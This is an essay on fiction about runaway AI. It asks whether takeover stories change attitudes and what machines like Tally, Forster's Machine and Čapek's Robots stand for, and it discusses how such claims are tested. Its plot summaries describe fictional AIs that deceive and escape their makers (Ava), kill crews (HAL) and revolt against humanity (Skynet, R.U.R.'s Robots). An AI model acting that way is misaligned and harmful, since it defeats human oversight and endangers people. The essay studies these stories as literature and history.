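# Fiction about runaway AI: what the stories stand for and whether they change attitudes

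## Two questions about AI takeover stories and how to test them

In an AI takeover story, a machine or machine system escapes its makers' control and gains power over people. Writers told such stories before electronic computers existed. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", artificial workers rise against humanity. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills most of its crew. Colossus, the defence computer of *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), and Skynet, the military network of the *Terminator* films, turn on all of humanity. Hermann (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, finds the same fear in two older stories, the Jewish legend of the golem and Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. The novelist Isaac Asimov called this fear the "Frankenstein complex".

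Many stories about AI fall outside the definition. In *Star Trek*, for example, the android officer Data wins his personal freedom at a trial and goes on serving with the crew. Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina* (2015), fits the definition because she fools two men and escapes, although she never has power over anyone else.

People make two kinds of claim about AI takeover stories, often together. One is that the stories change what people believe or do about technology. The other is that the machine in the story stands for something else. These claims need different evidence. Finding out whether *The Terminator* made people more afraid of computers requires studying its viewers, while working out what Skynet stands for requires interpreting the film.

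Scholars often conflate the two questions. Hughes and Kitzinger (2008), in *Science fiction fears?*, reviewed academic work on science in fiction and found almost no research on audiences. A special issue of *Public Understanding of Science* was about how audiences perceive science in literature and film, but none of its ten articles studied an audience. A 1999 article on popular imagery and attitudes to cloning claimed, without any research on the public, that mixing science fiction with science fact had changed public attitudes. Officials also conflate the questions. In 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI, quoted by Hermann, remarked that popular culture would lead a non-specialist to picture a humanoid robot, perhaps a murderous one. That may well be true, but in the quoted passage the committee infers what viewers think from what films contain.

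### Literal and figurative readings

Suppose that in a short story, a port buys a machine called Tally to draw up the dockers' shifts. Tally does this well, so the port lets it set wages too, and Tally pays the dockers in tokens that only the port's shop accepts. Then it starts deciding who may live near the docks. When the harbour master goes to switch it off, the door won't open because his name is no longer on the day's rota.

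A literal reading treats the machine in a story as an example of what real machines may do. On this reading, the story of Tally is a warning about handing over decisions one at a time until the off switch is behind a door that the machine controls. A figurative reading treats the machine as standing for something else, such as a class, an army, a company, or a technical system that has grown too big for anyone to redirect. Tally would most obviously stand for the company that owns the port. The company sets the wages, owns the shop, and can drop a man from the rota, and nobody in town can find the person who made the decision.

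Readers don't have to choose between the literal and figurative readings. *Orga is not Mecha* (Heffernan, 2023) takes up the literary scholar Seo-Young Chu's definition of science fiction as "counterfigurative literalization". Roughly, this means that the genre turns what would elsewhere be a figure of speech into a solid object in the plot. "The company is a machine" is a tired metaphor, and Tally is that metaphor turned into an actual machine, with a door and a power supply.

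Hermann favours the figurative reading for most AI in films. She argues that films need antagonists and victims, so film-makers give machines a will of their own, whatever real machines can do. Viewers who take this literally get a false picture of the technology and lose sight of the people who build and run it. She calls this "sociotechnical blindness", a borrowed term for the belief that AI systems came to be as they are without human intervention. Part of her argument is tied to 2021, because she was comparing films with the machines of that year. The accuracy of a literal reading changes as machines change, but whether Tally stands for the port company does not depend on what computers can do.

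The questions of meaning and effects are connected in one way, because what a viewer takes the machine to stand for determines which beliefs the story could shift. A docker who thinks Tally stands for the company may come away angrier at his employer but no more worried about computers. A researcher who asked him only about computers would then record no effect.

### How a story could change a mind

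Cultivation is the theory that long exposure to a medium or genre gradually shifts viewers' beliefs towards what it depicts. George Gerbner and his colleagues developed it for television, and claimed that heavy viewers held exaggerated beliefs about the amount of violence in society. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research*, the classic theory treats television as a single system of messages, so it does not deal with the impact of any one programme or genre. Takeover stories need a narrower version of the theory. *A Narrative Perspective on Genre-Specific Cultivation* (Bilandzic and Busselle, 2012) describes viewers who internalise messages from the particular genres they watch, because each genre repeats its typical plots, characters and morals. If that is how cultivation works, asking whether *The Terminator* made people fear AI is a badly framed question,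 because thirty years of similar films might have done so without any one of them mattering much.

Transportation, which means absorption in a story, can by contrast happen in one sitting. Researchers think it makes people easier to persuade, partly because an absorbed viewer does not stop to argue back. If so, a film should persuade viewers who are gripped by it more than viewers who are bored.

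Another possible route is framing. A frame is a storyline that gives people an idea of what an issue is about. Two that researchers often use for AI are "social progress", in which the technology improves lives, and "Pandora's box", in which nobody can take it back once it is released. Takeover films present the second frame. A newspaper editor who puts a metal skull from *The Terminator* above an article on AI uses that frame without the plot, so framing can reach people who have never seen the film.

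Stories may also have the more modest effect of giving people examples to use in discussion. Hughes and Kitzinger ran 20 focus groups with 133 people in England and Wales about genetically modified crops, stem cell research and nanotechnology. The participants named more than 40 books and films. Frankenstein came up unprompted in about half the groups, and participants used it to express opposite opinions. Sometimes they used it to express a fear of scientists making people, but one woman brought up "Franken foods" to laugh at the scare, with its monster carrots chasing people down the street. Someone who says that a new system is "like Skynet" has found a handy word, but it is unclear whether she would have worried just as much without it.

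So far this has concerned individuals and their conversations, but institutions also have visions of the future. The science-studies scholar Sheila Jasanoff uses the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a shared vision of a desirable technological future that institutions adopt and act on. A takeover story can hardly be one, since almost nobody wants the future in it. But it could still support one by depicting the outcome that a programme promises to prevent.

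It also matters whom a story is supposed to have changed. Most members of the public have little individual say over technology, while any one of a small number of officials can start or stop a programme. Campaigners can use a story without believing it, so the question for them is whether it won attention or damaged their credibility. AI researchers might take from fiction a problem to work on, a name for it, or a reason to enter the field. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) note in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* that Skynet occasionally appears in the technical literature as a negative vision of AI.

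Experts tend to assume that fiction frightens lay people and inspires professionals, according to *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of the English-language research on science fiction's images of AI and robots. Jenny Kitzinger (2010, summarised by Pintér) called the first half of this assumption the "sci-fi alibi", because scientists who blame films for public worries about a technology then don't have to answer those worries. So a claim that films scared people sometimes serves to defend the technology, and it deserves as much checking as an engineer's claim that *Star Trek* inspired him.

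### What counts as evidence of an effect

Take the claim that takeover films make people afraid of AI. The possible evidence for it, from weakest to strongest, looks like this:

1. An anecdote. Somebody reports that a film changed his mind, or everyone else's. This shows that an effect is conceivable and suggests where to look. It cannot show how common the effect is, or even that it happened, because people are poor witnesses to their own influences. Hughes and Kitzinger point out that people who claim to believe nothing in the newspapers go on to argue from news reports, and that talk about what one takes from fiction is partly a performance of who one is.
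2. A correlation. A one-off survey finds that people who watch more of these films fear AI more. This shows that the two go together in some population, and how closely. It cannot show which came first, or whether a third thing produced both.
3. A panel survey. Researchers question the same people at least twice. If heavy viewers grow more fearful between spring and autumn than light viewers who started out equally fearful, then at least the viewing came before the change. Some other influence could still have pushed the heavy viewers. (The word is a trap. Polling firms also call their standing pools of respondents "panels", and a single survey of such a pool is only a correlation.)
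4. A randomised experiment. Researchers decide by lot who watches a takeover film and who watches something else. Since only chance separates the two groups, a difference too large for chance must come from the film. What the experiment usually measures, though, is an opinion on a questionnaire shortly after a viewing that the participants did not choose. Most of the comparison group will also have seen films of this kind before, so the result is the effect of one more film. That makes it a good test of transportation and a poor one of cultivation.

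A correlation between watching takeover films and distrusting machines does not show that the films cause the distrust, because people choose what they watch. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, 400 of whom distrust machines, and takeover films have no effect on anyone. Half of the 400 watch such films because they enjoy seeing their suspicions on screen, compared with a quarter of the other 600. Of the 350 viewers, 200 (57%) distrust machines, compared with 200 of the 650 non-viewers (31%). A survey of this town would find a 26-point gap that the films did not cause. Selection can also hide a real effect. If people who love technology watch more science fiction, viewers will seem positive about AI even if the films have made them slightly more uneasy about it.

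Adjusting for age, sex or education does not fix this, because people were sorted by their earlier distrust. A 2015 US survey by Liang and Lee, included in Pintér's review, found that science-fiction viewing was associated with fear of robots and AI even after demographic adjustments, but the same objection applies.

A before-and-after comparison would help, but researchers do not always make one. Kumar and Rukmini had 128 engineering students watch films and read an article about humans and robots, after which 77.3% expected mechanisation to transform the world by 2030. Pintér points out that nobody knows what the students thought beforehand. He concludes that the field has few experiments and lacks long-term studies. Most confident statements about the public therefore rest on the second item in the list.

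None of the four is much use for testing a claim that a story influenced a single president or minister. That requires reconstructing the decision from diaries, minutes, memos and interviews, and asking whether it would have gone differently without the story. The case is stronger if a dated record shows that the official saw the film, a question or order soon afterwards mentions it, and no earlier documents point to the same decision. It is stronger still if some detail of the decision could only have come from the film. Memoirs have to be read with care, since people often write them after the film has become famous and the connection makes a nice story. Staff who already wanted the policy may also have used the film as a chance to push for it, in which case it affected the timing and perhaps little else. A sound reconstruction is better evidence about one decision than any survey or experiment,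 but it doesn't show how films affect audiences in general.

### Testing a figurative reading

The claim that Tally stands for the port company is about a text, so it should be checked first against the text, since it can't be tested with a control group. A reading should fit the details, especially the odd ones. For example, Tally pays in tokens, which are of no use to a computer. They were once useful to employers, because workers paid in company tokens had to buy from the company shop.

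The author's own statements are also evidence, especially early ones. A letter from the year of writing in which she said the story was about her father's employer would be strong support. An interview thirty years later, after critics had already proposed the idea to her, would be weaker. If she never mentioned it, that would not settle the question, since authors put things into stories that they did not plan. The setting in which she wrote matters too. A dock strike in her town the previous winter, for example, would make the company reading more likely. But a critic can find a strike, a war or a scandal in any decade, so a match with the times is weak evidence by itself.

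The last and hardest test is whether the reading explains something that its rivals do not. The tokens make much more sense if Tally stands for the company than if it stands for a government bureaucracy or is just a computer. An easily forgotten rival explanation is that the plot needed the detail. Hermann's point about drama therefore weakens figurative readings as well as literal ones. If film-makers give machines a will because a film needs an antagonist, a machine's will is no evidence that the machine stands for a dictator.

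Some published readings do better on this than others. Hermann cites an interpretation of HAL as a metaphor for organisations that cannot admit their flaws and blame "human error" instead. In the film, HAL wrongly reports a fault and then attributes the discrepancy to human error, so this reading explains a specific piece of dialogue that "computer goes mad" does not. Hermann reads the all-powerful systems more loosely, treating Skynet, Colossus, the rulers of *The Matrix*, VIKI in *I, Robot* and others as expressions of the individual's helplessness before "superordinate structures". It is hard to think of a takeover story that this would not fit, so it explains little about any one of them.

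The list of candidates also grows quickly. Elephant in the Lab's *AI, science fiction and the need for a human-centric approach in academia* quotes the novelist Kim Stanley Robinson, who wrote in 2016 that "Science itself is the artificial intelligence we fear will take over". His remark describes a fear without referring to a particular story. To turn it into a reading, someone would have to find a story whose details make sense if the machine stands for science but not if it stands for a company or an army.

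## The Machine Stops: dependence on a system nobody directs

A runaway machine can stand for a technical system that has grown too big for anyone to redirect. E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) fits this reading best, but the argument behind it is nearly fifty years older. Samuel Butler, later a novelist, was farming sheep in New Zealand when he read Darwin. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he got hold of *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived, and in late 1862 he published a dialogue about it in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. The following June, The Press printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius".

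### Butler on machines that need people

Butler asks his readers to think of machines as a new kingdom of life, which began with the lever and had already produced the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day. Machines change far faster than animals do. Butler says usefulness determines which machines survive, as natural selection does among animals, because people keep the machines that serve them and build more. Steam engines can't breed, but because people build them, they can spread without wanting anything.

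Butler expects machines to treat us kindly, much as we treat horses and dogs, because they need people to feed, repair and reproduce them. But people also depend on machines, and every day more people spend their lives tending them. He concludes that the machines will eventually rule. He proposes destroying every machine immediately, and takes any objection that this is impossible as proof that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

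That last step doesn't follow, because people can depend on machines so much that giving them up would cause great suffering, and still not be ruled by them. A city can't give up its water supply either, and the people who control the valves might govern the city, but the reservoir does not.

In *Erewhon* (1872), Butler gave the argument to an imaginary professor. The novel's narrator comes across a country whose people keep broken machines in a museum, and learns that the professor's treatise, *The Book of the Machines*, persuaded their ancestors to get rid of machines. The obvious objection is that machines have no will of their own. The professor answers that people have none either, because whatever a person does is the only thing that could have happened, like a dead leaf falling when the wind shakes the tree. This determinism covers everything that happens, so it can't explain why machines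 in particular should prevail.

The Erewhonians nevertheless stop the machines through politics, which leads to a civil war. They destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years, a figure they settle on after long argument over a type of mangle that washerwomen used. Another Erewhonian writer argues that machines are only extra limbs that people carry outside their bodies. Butler took this argument from a second article he had written for The Press, and in a later preface he wrote that it led him to a theory he believed to be sound. He went on to develop the idea of machines as limbs, not the case for war against them, so he probably didn't favor destroying machines himself.

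### What Forster's Machine does

In a 1940s essay called "A Book That Influenced Me", Forster chose *Erewhon* and praised its way of muddling the actual with the impossible. He wrote in the introduction to his collected stories (1947) that *The Machine Stops* was a reaction to "one of the earlier heavens of H. G. Wells". He didn't say which, but it was probably *A Modern Utopia* (1905), in which a well-run world state uses machinery to free people from drudgery. Forster made that remark nearly forty years after the story, but it is consistent with his diary from January 1908. After the aviator Henri Farman flew a circuit of about a kilometre that month, Forster complained that science was enslaving man to machines.

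In the story, people live underground, each alone in a hexagonal room. They press buttons to get food, clothes, a bath, music, a bed or a doctor. Vashti, the main character, knows several thousand people without meeting them in person. She gives ten-minute lectures to people who watch from their own armchairs. Her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the earth, begs her to visit because he wants to speak to her "not through the wearisome Machine".

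The Machine has no hostile will. Kuno's harshest charge against it is that it would let people die if it could work without them. The Machine's most frightening act is a repair. Kuno climbs an old ventilation shaft and bursts out onto the surface, leaving a hole through which the city's air escapes. The Mending Apparatus, a mass of long white worms, comes up to close the hole and clears away everything loose around it, taking Kuno along with the brushwood and ferns. When a woman who lives on the surface runs to help him, a worm pierces her throat.

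By this time the Machine's designers are dead. They left full directions, and each of their successors has mastered some portion of them, but "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole". People rely on repair and worship instead of understanding. The Mending Apparatus fixes faults at once, so nobody needs to ask what caused them. The Book of the Machine tells people which button to press, and Vashti kisses it three times before she goes to sleep. After Kuno's escape the authorities abolish respirators, which ends visits to the surface. A celebrated lecturer reassures people that tenth-hand ideas are better than direct observation. People then begin to worship the Machine openly, though they avoid the word "religion".

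The Machine's failure starts with gasping sighs in the recorded music. Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. It promises to forward her complaint to the Central Committee, which takes no complaints directly. Before anyone fixes the sighs, she comes to hear them as part of the tune. People also get used to mouldy fruit and stinking bathwater. Then the beds stop coming, and the Committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. Somebody asks the inhabitants of Sumatra to study the workings of the central power station, which is in France. Finally, communications, air and light fail. Thousands die from the shock of silence alone, because they have heard the Machine's hum since birth.

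Butler imagined humans as physicians to the machines, "thoroughly acquainted with their constitutions". Forster's humans have let that knowledge lapse, so when the system that repairs everything breaks down, nobody can fix it. In most takeover stories the danger is that people can't switch the machine off, but Forster's humans die because their machine stops on its own.

### Technological momentum and German petrol

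Sixty years after Forster's story, the American historian Thomas Hughes published an article about a real system that its owners found hard to stop. He asked why a German chemical company kept investing in hydrogenation, in this case making petrol from coal by adding hydrogen under high pressure, and how this drew the company into a contract with the Nazi government.

Little was fixed at the beginning. BASF's *1927 / Kohlehydrierung* dates the company's high-pressure synthesis of ammonia to 1913. The same year, in a separate project, the chemist Friedrich Bergius patented a way to get liquid fuel from coal. BASF opened a large plant at Leuna in 1917, during the First World War. By the armistice it owned a lot of expensive high-pressure equipment and employed many people who knew how to run it.

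The equipment and the people needed peacetime work. Methanol came next, in 1923, and then coal. *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry* (Stranges, 1984) explains that Bergius got rather little petrol, and of poor quality, because he had not investigated different catalysts and had tried to do everything in one step. Scientists and engineers at Leuna corrected both faults in 1925–26, and the first tank car of coal petrol left the plant in 1927.

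Natural oil then became cheap, and the plan to make oil from coal nearly failed because of what HKW's *The Magnifying Glass* calls its "horrendous costs". IG Farben, the combine that now included BASF, could have written the money off. Instead, it signed the "Gasoline Agreement" of 1933 with a government whose party had recently been attacking the company. It hoped for guaranteed sales, and so got the state to change a market that its product did not suit. During the Second World War, Distillations magazine notes, the hydrogenation works helped to keep Germany fighting.

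Hughes used the term technological momentum for the way a large technical system becomes harder to redirect as money, skills and institutions gather around it. In his later history of electric power, which Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) quotes, he counted organisations as well as hardware as part of the moving mass. Companies, government agencies, professional societies and colleges shape the system, and it shapes them. A system can have this momentum without a will of its own, because many people's jobs, training and savings depend on it carrying on.

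Forster's plot matches most of the steps:

| Step in Hughes's account | In *The Machine Stops* |
|---|---|
| A few inventors could still go in several directions | Nearly all of this is over before the story opens. Kuno reminds his mother that men made the Machine |
| Money and hardware pile up | Every bed on earth is the same size, because another size would mean "vast alterations in the Machine" |
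| Trained people look for new work for the system | No counterpart |
| Organisations gather around it | The Central Committee, the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, the public nurseries, the lecturers |
| Conditions change, and people adjust the surroundings to suit the system | The Committee won't let Kuno father a child, because he is the wrong type for life in the Machine |
| Pressure on several parts at once turns the system | Rebels tried something long ago, and their bones lie around the exits |

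The gap in the third row matters because the push at Leuna came from skilled people who had mastered high pressure and wanted another use for it, and Forster's Machine has no such people. It carries on because stopping it would be more trouble. Forster writes of the air-ships, which fly empty, that it was "easier to keep it up than to stop it or to diminish it". The Society Pages objects that Hughes's label, "momentum", implies movement, when what he describes often ends in paralysis, for which programmers have the better term "lock-in". The same objection applies to Forster's story, which is mostly about lock-in.

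### Winner and the use of Frankenstein

The political theorist Langdon Winner gave the name "autonomous technology" to the belief that technology develops and governs beyond human direction. His 1977 book of that title traces the belief through political thought. He thinks people who feel they have lost control are noticing something real, though he doesn't think machines are secretly alive. His reason is that large systems have requirements, and meeting them takes away people's choices.

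Winner's idea of reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to fit the means they happen to have, closely matches Forster's story. Vashti would like a smaller bed but can't have one, and by the end she and her friends have stopped resenting much worse things, including the sighs that interrupt the music.

Winner closes the book with Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. In his reading, Victor Frankenstein's fault is that he releases the creature into the world and then takes no interest in how it will live there. When it opens its eyes, he runs away and tries to forget about it. This moral is more useful than the usual one, that certain things should not be made at all, because it gives an inventor something to do other than stop. It only partly fits Forster's story. The Machine's designers left full directions, and the neglect came from later generations, whose members each learned a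 portion of them and lost sight of the whole, for which Forster blames humanity's desire for comfort.

### Momentum or determinism?

Technological determinism is a stronger claim than momentum: it holds that technology follows its own logic and determines the shape of society regardless of what people choose. Hughes rejected it, arguing in a 1994 essay that society mostly shapes a system while it is young, and that the system shapes society more as it matures. The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?* therefore places him between the determinists and the social constructivists, who hold that social groups decide what a technology becomes.

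Forster's narrator says that the Central Committee no more caused the new religion and the loss of respirators than kings caused war. It had yielded to "some invincible pressure, which came no one knew whither". This sounds like determinism, but the narrator adds that it is "convenient" to call this progress, which reads more like mockery than agreement.

Other details count against determinism. An earlier civilisation built racing aeroplanes to keep pace with the sun, and the public applauded them, but the Committee declared the pursuit illegal. A few officials were therefore able to stop a popular technology. That civilisation also had the tunnels and cars, but used them to take people to things, whereas Vashti's contemporaries have things brought to them. The two societies lived very differently with the same equipment, so the equipment didn't determine how they lived.

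Determinism and momentum both predict that an old system will be very hard to change, but they disagree about whether it could have developed differently at the start. The Machine's early years would settle the question, but Forster's story begins centuries too late to show them. The little history he gives favours momentum. His characters believe in determinism, and that belief helped make them dependent on the Machine.

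Neither idea accounts for the whole story. March-Russel, in *When the Machine Stops*, reads it as a tale of technological alienation, which better explains Vashti's horror at being touched and the last pages, where mother and son weep for "the sin against the body". Hughes doesn't discuss bodies, and momentum explains only how the Machine governs and why nobody mends it, which is perhaps a third of the text.

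### The people who decide

HiLobrow's *Best 1909 Adventures (7)* (2019) says it is unclear who programs the Machine. Many historians see that vagueness as the problem with such stories. Understanding Society's *Technology and culture* (2009) summarises their view as being that technology is a social product "all the way down", and Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, reports that most historians see technologies as products of society and open to democratic control. If they are right, calling technology unstoppable helps the people who could stop it avoid blame. For example, saying that momentum carried IG Farben into its agreement with the Nazis leaves out the role of Carl Bosch, who ran the company.

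Forster's story is open to the charge that it hides the people responsible. Somebody examines every newborn and kills those who look likely to grow strong, but Forster describes this in the passive voice and never says who does it. Somebody also sentences people to "Homelessness", which means death on the surface. The Central Committee has members, but none of them ever appears. A reader who blames the Machine for everything has missed that people are running a dictatorship. In Forster's defence, he does show how they stay hidden. Two committees pass Vashti's complaint back and forth, and when she asks whether others have complained, she is refused an answer because, the narrator explains, the question was "unmechanical".

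Hughes answers the charge better than Forster does, because he accepts that people can redirect a system and says when it is easiest. In 1923 BASF could have dropped coal petrol and lost little more than the cost of some research. By 1933 dropping it meant abandoning a plant, a workforce and a policy with which Bosch had identified himself. Momentum explains why that decision was harder, but it was still a decision. Mature systems can also change direction if enough of their parts come under pressure together. Hughes gives the example of the American car industry in the 1970s, which moved to smaller and cleaner cars when petrol prices, foreign competitors, environmental campaigners and new laws all pushed the same way. In *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, Sovacool, Lovell and Ting add phases for these later changes to Hughes's scheme, which had stopped at momentum and style. The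 philosopher Andrew Feenberg argues in his essay *Momentum* that technology "is not fate", though people are clearly not free to make whatever they please.

In *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary complains that almost every influential American who talks about AI presents it as an outside force to which people must adapt. His main example is a video lecture by Senator Bernie Sanders, whose remedies include a 32-hour week and public health insurance. These would soften AI's effects without determining what people build. But the complaint is only half fair to Sanders, who also points to the people who could profit from AI when he says he doesn't want it merely to enrich "a small number of multi-billionaires".

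Zachary only partly sides with the historians. He quotes a later essay in which Winner calls their favourite concepts "distinctly impotent" for dealing with current matters. It is much easier to show afterwards that a technology could have developed differently than to tell someone facing a half-built system which part to try to change. Zachary also describes a case in which the belief that a technology was coming helped to bring it about. In 1939 Einstein signed a letter warning Roosevelt about atomic bombs and pointing to Germany. The letter led to the Manhattan Project, though Germany never mounted a sustained effort to build a bomb.

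### Who read Butler and Forster

There is good evidence that people who thought about machines had read Butler. Alan Turing cited the machine chapters of *Erewhon* in his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. In a talk the next year, he said that we should expect machines to take control "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*". This proves he had read the book, though he may well have reached the conclusion first and remembered Butler afterwards. The historian Lewis Mumford discussed the 1863 letter in *The Pentagon of Power* (1970), and the web page *darwin among the machines* records that its author found Butler through Mumford. The technology writer Nicholas Carr says on his blog, Rough Type, that he knew the letter mainly from quotations in a book by George Dyson that takes its title from the letter. In Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), a crusade against thinking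 machines is called the Butlerian Jihad, which Sci Phi Journal takes as an allusion to Butler.

Other links are weaker. Somebody posted the machine chapters on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, under the title *the book of machines chapter 8*. The poster finds it "incredible" that people were already having these discussions so soon after Darwin. The poster was surprised to find familiar ideas in a book from 1872, so they had not learned those ideas from it.

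There is less evidence that Forster's story had any influence. Critics mostly ignored *The Machine Stops* for much of the twentieth century or treated it as a youthful folly, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books*, so it can hardly have shaped public opinion of machines in those decades. HiLobrow calls the Pixar film *WALL·E* (2008), with its fat, helpless humans and failing automated systems, a version of the same parable, but a shared plot doesn't show that the film-makers had read the story. There is also no known evidence that Forster influenced Hughes. *Technology and Society* (Johnson and Wetmore, 2008), a reader from MIT Press, includes both *The Machine Stops* (chapter 2) and Hughes's essay on momentum (chapter 9), so students who use it can compare the two.

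## R.U.R.: the robot revolt as a story about workers and owners

Forster's Machine has no desires, so it never rebels. The usual model for stories of revolt is Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818). Winner stressed that Victor Frankenstein abandons the creature he has made. The creature learns to speak and read by spying on a family, but people find him so hideous that they drive him away. He then demands that Victor make him a companion, and Liberties' *Monster of the Enlightenment* treats this demand as the novel's central conflict. Victor starts making one but destroys it because he fears the children the pair might have. The creature takes revenge by killing Victor's friend and Victor's bride. He blames how people have treated him: "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend."

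People who feared the workers soon used Frankenstein's monster in political arguments, and so did people who thought the workers' masters had wronged them. In 1824 George Canning, the British foreign secretary, argued in the House of Commons against freeing the slaves of the West Indies at once. He said that releasing a man with an adult's strength and a child's reason would be to raise up a creature like the one in a recent romance. Elizabeth Gaskell turned the image against employers in *Mary Barton* (1848), her novel about the Manchester mills. Her narrator compares uneducated workers to the monster, whom she wrongly calls Frankenstein, and asks why "we" have made them what they are. In 1866 the magazine Punch drew the reformer John Bright creeping past a gigantic working man, whom his campaign for the vote had roused.

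The critic Franco Moretti argued that the creature in *Frankenstein* is the proletariat, because he has no name, is made from parts of many bodies and belongs to his maker. Those details fit, but there is only one creature, and Victor never gives him any work. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* has many robots, and they are put to work. The Nevada State Journal's *Russians at Large* (1922) described the play's plot as "the Frankenstein business on a wholesale scale".

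### The cheapest worker

In the 1923 English version of Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the Robots are made of flesh, not metal. Old Rossum, a physiologist, discovers a substance that behaves like living matter and spends ten years making a man who lives for three days. Young Rossum, an engineer, thinks this is absurd. He leaves out everything a worker doesn't need, including the ability to feel happy or play the piano. His successors mix the paste for a thousand Robots at a time in a kneading trough, prepare livers and brains in vats, and spin nerves and veins in a mill.

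Domin, the general manager, tells Helena Glory, a visitor from the Humanity League, that the best worker is the cheapest one. A Robot costs $150 with its clothes, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier. It replaces two and a half workmen and costs three-quarters of a cent an hour to run. Glory has come to liberate the Robots and pay them wages. The managers find this funny because a Robot wouldn't want to buy anything.

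Prices have already fallen to a third of what they were. Busman, who runs the business side, expects them to reach a tenth within five years and says that any factory without Robots will go out of business. Alquist, the company's builder, points out that every worker in the world will then be unemployed. Domin agrees and regards this as the goal. He says that within ten years goods will be practically free and people will live only to perfect themselves.

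Ten years later, American workers have rioted and smashed Robots, and people have armed the Robots against the workers. Governments have bought Robots as soldiers, which according to one newspaper have killed over 700,000 people in occupied territory. Women have stopped having children, and Dr Gall, who designs the Robots, can explain this only by saying that they have made people superfluous. Nobody dares to propose stopping production altogether. The universities petition to limit it, but the shareholders refuse, governments want larger armies and manufacturers keep ordering more Robots.

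Then an organisation of Robots at Havre orders all Robots to kill mankind, save the factories and go back to work. While the Robots surround the house, the managers argue about whose fault it is. Gall confesses that he made a few hundred Robots more irritable because Helena had begged him to give them souls. Busman calculates that this is about one Robot in a million and dismisses it. He blames the number of Robots, which he says the management never controlled, because "It's the demand that controls the output". Alquist blames everyone in the room for pursuing profit and progress. The play doesn't settle who is right, but Gall has a better case than Busman allows, because a few Robots could be enough to lead a revolt, and Radius, who leads the attack, is one of those Gall altered.

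The managers think they have one thing left to bargain with, Old Rossum's manuscript, without which nobody can make Robots, but Helena burned it that morning, hoping to close the factory. Busman tries to buy the Robots off with half a billion in banknotes and cheques, and dies on the fence his colleagues have electrified. The Robots kill everyone but Alquist, whom Radius spares because "He works with his hands like the Robots". A year later they have dug a billion tons of coal and are running nine million spindles day and night, with no room left for the goods and nobody to use them. They are also dying out, because they can't make more Robots. In the last scene two of them, Primus and a second Helena, each offer to die in the other's place, and Alquist sends them off as Adam and Eve.

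English-speaking audiences got a somewhat different play from the one Čapek wrote. Seton Hill University's *RUR* explains that the translator, Paul Selver, merged two Robot characters and toned down the ending. In the original, Damon, the Robot lost in the merger, offers himself for dissection and screams at Alquist to go on cutting. *The Phenomenology of Robots* (Kinyon, 1999) quotes the Czech manifesto, in which the Robots call themselves the "first racial organization" of their kind. The English version changes this to the "first International organization", which makes them sound much more like communists.

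### The argument in London

The play reached London in the spring of 1923. On 21 June the theatre held a public debate on its meaning, with the writer G. K. Chesterton, the MP Commander Kenworthy and Bernard Shaw. According to The Spectator (1923), Chesterton took for granted that the play was about capitalism. He described Bright and his ally Richard Cobden as reckless romantics who did not know what they were committing their country to. Kenworthy thought the play was about the madness of war and the need for internationalism, and aptly cited the scientists' attempt to break up the unity of the Robots. Domin plans to open a factory in every country and make "National Robots" of different colours and languages, so that they will hate each other and leave people alone, but he never gets to build one.

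*"R.U.R." at St. Martin's*, a review in The Spectator in May 1923, called the play a melodrama that one could mistake for a play of ideas. New York critics had been more willing to find a meaning in it, and Blackbird's *Producer's Note* (1923) quotes one who called it "murderous social satire".

Čapek replied to the London debate in the Saturday Review, complaining that critics paid too much attention to the Robots when he was "much more interested in men". The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* quotes his description of the plot as a "comedy of science", in which "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands". Old Rossum stands for nineteenth-century scientific materialism and wants to prove God unnecessary, while Young Rossum is a modern scientist who only wants to manufacture. Čapek also called the play a comedy of truth. He was interested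 in a conflict in which every side has a good case. Domin is right that machines free people from drudgery, he wrote, Alquist is right that this demoralises them, and the Robots are right to revolt.

So Čapek took neither Chesterton's side nor Kenworthy's. But he was answering critics more than two years after the première, and his statement that everyone is right rules out few readings of the play.

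### Four readings against the text

Reading the Robots as workers explains the most about the play. The managers have to blow a whistle at noon or the Robots won't stop working, and Radius spares Alquist because he works with his hands. Čapek had the idea long before *R.U.R.* In *The System* (1908), a story he wrote with his brother Josef, a factory owner removes every human interest from his workers until they revolt. But *R.U.R.* also has a human working class. Armed Robots put down the human workers when they riot, before the Robots themselves revolt, so a Robot can hardly stand for the American worker it is shooting at. It fits better as the worker an employer would like to have, one without appetites, wages or a family. This reading also makes sense of why human births stop in the play. The company's engineer calls childhood "a sheer absurdity" and a waste of time, and an economy that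 values people only for output has no reason to want children. The MIT Press Reader likewise connects the claim that one Robot can replace "two and a half" workmen with the efficiency movement that began shortly before the First World War.

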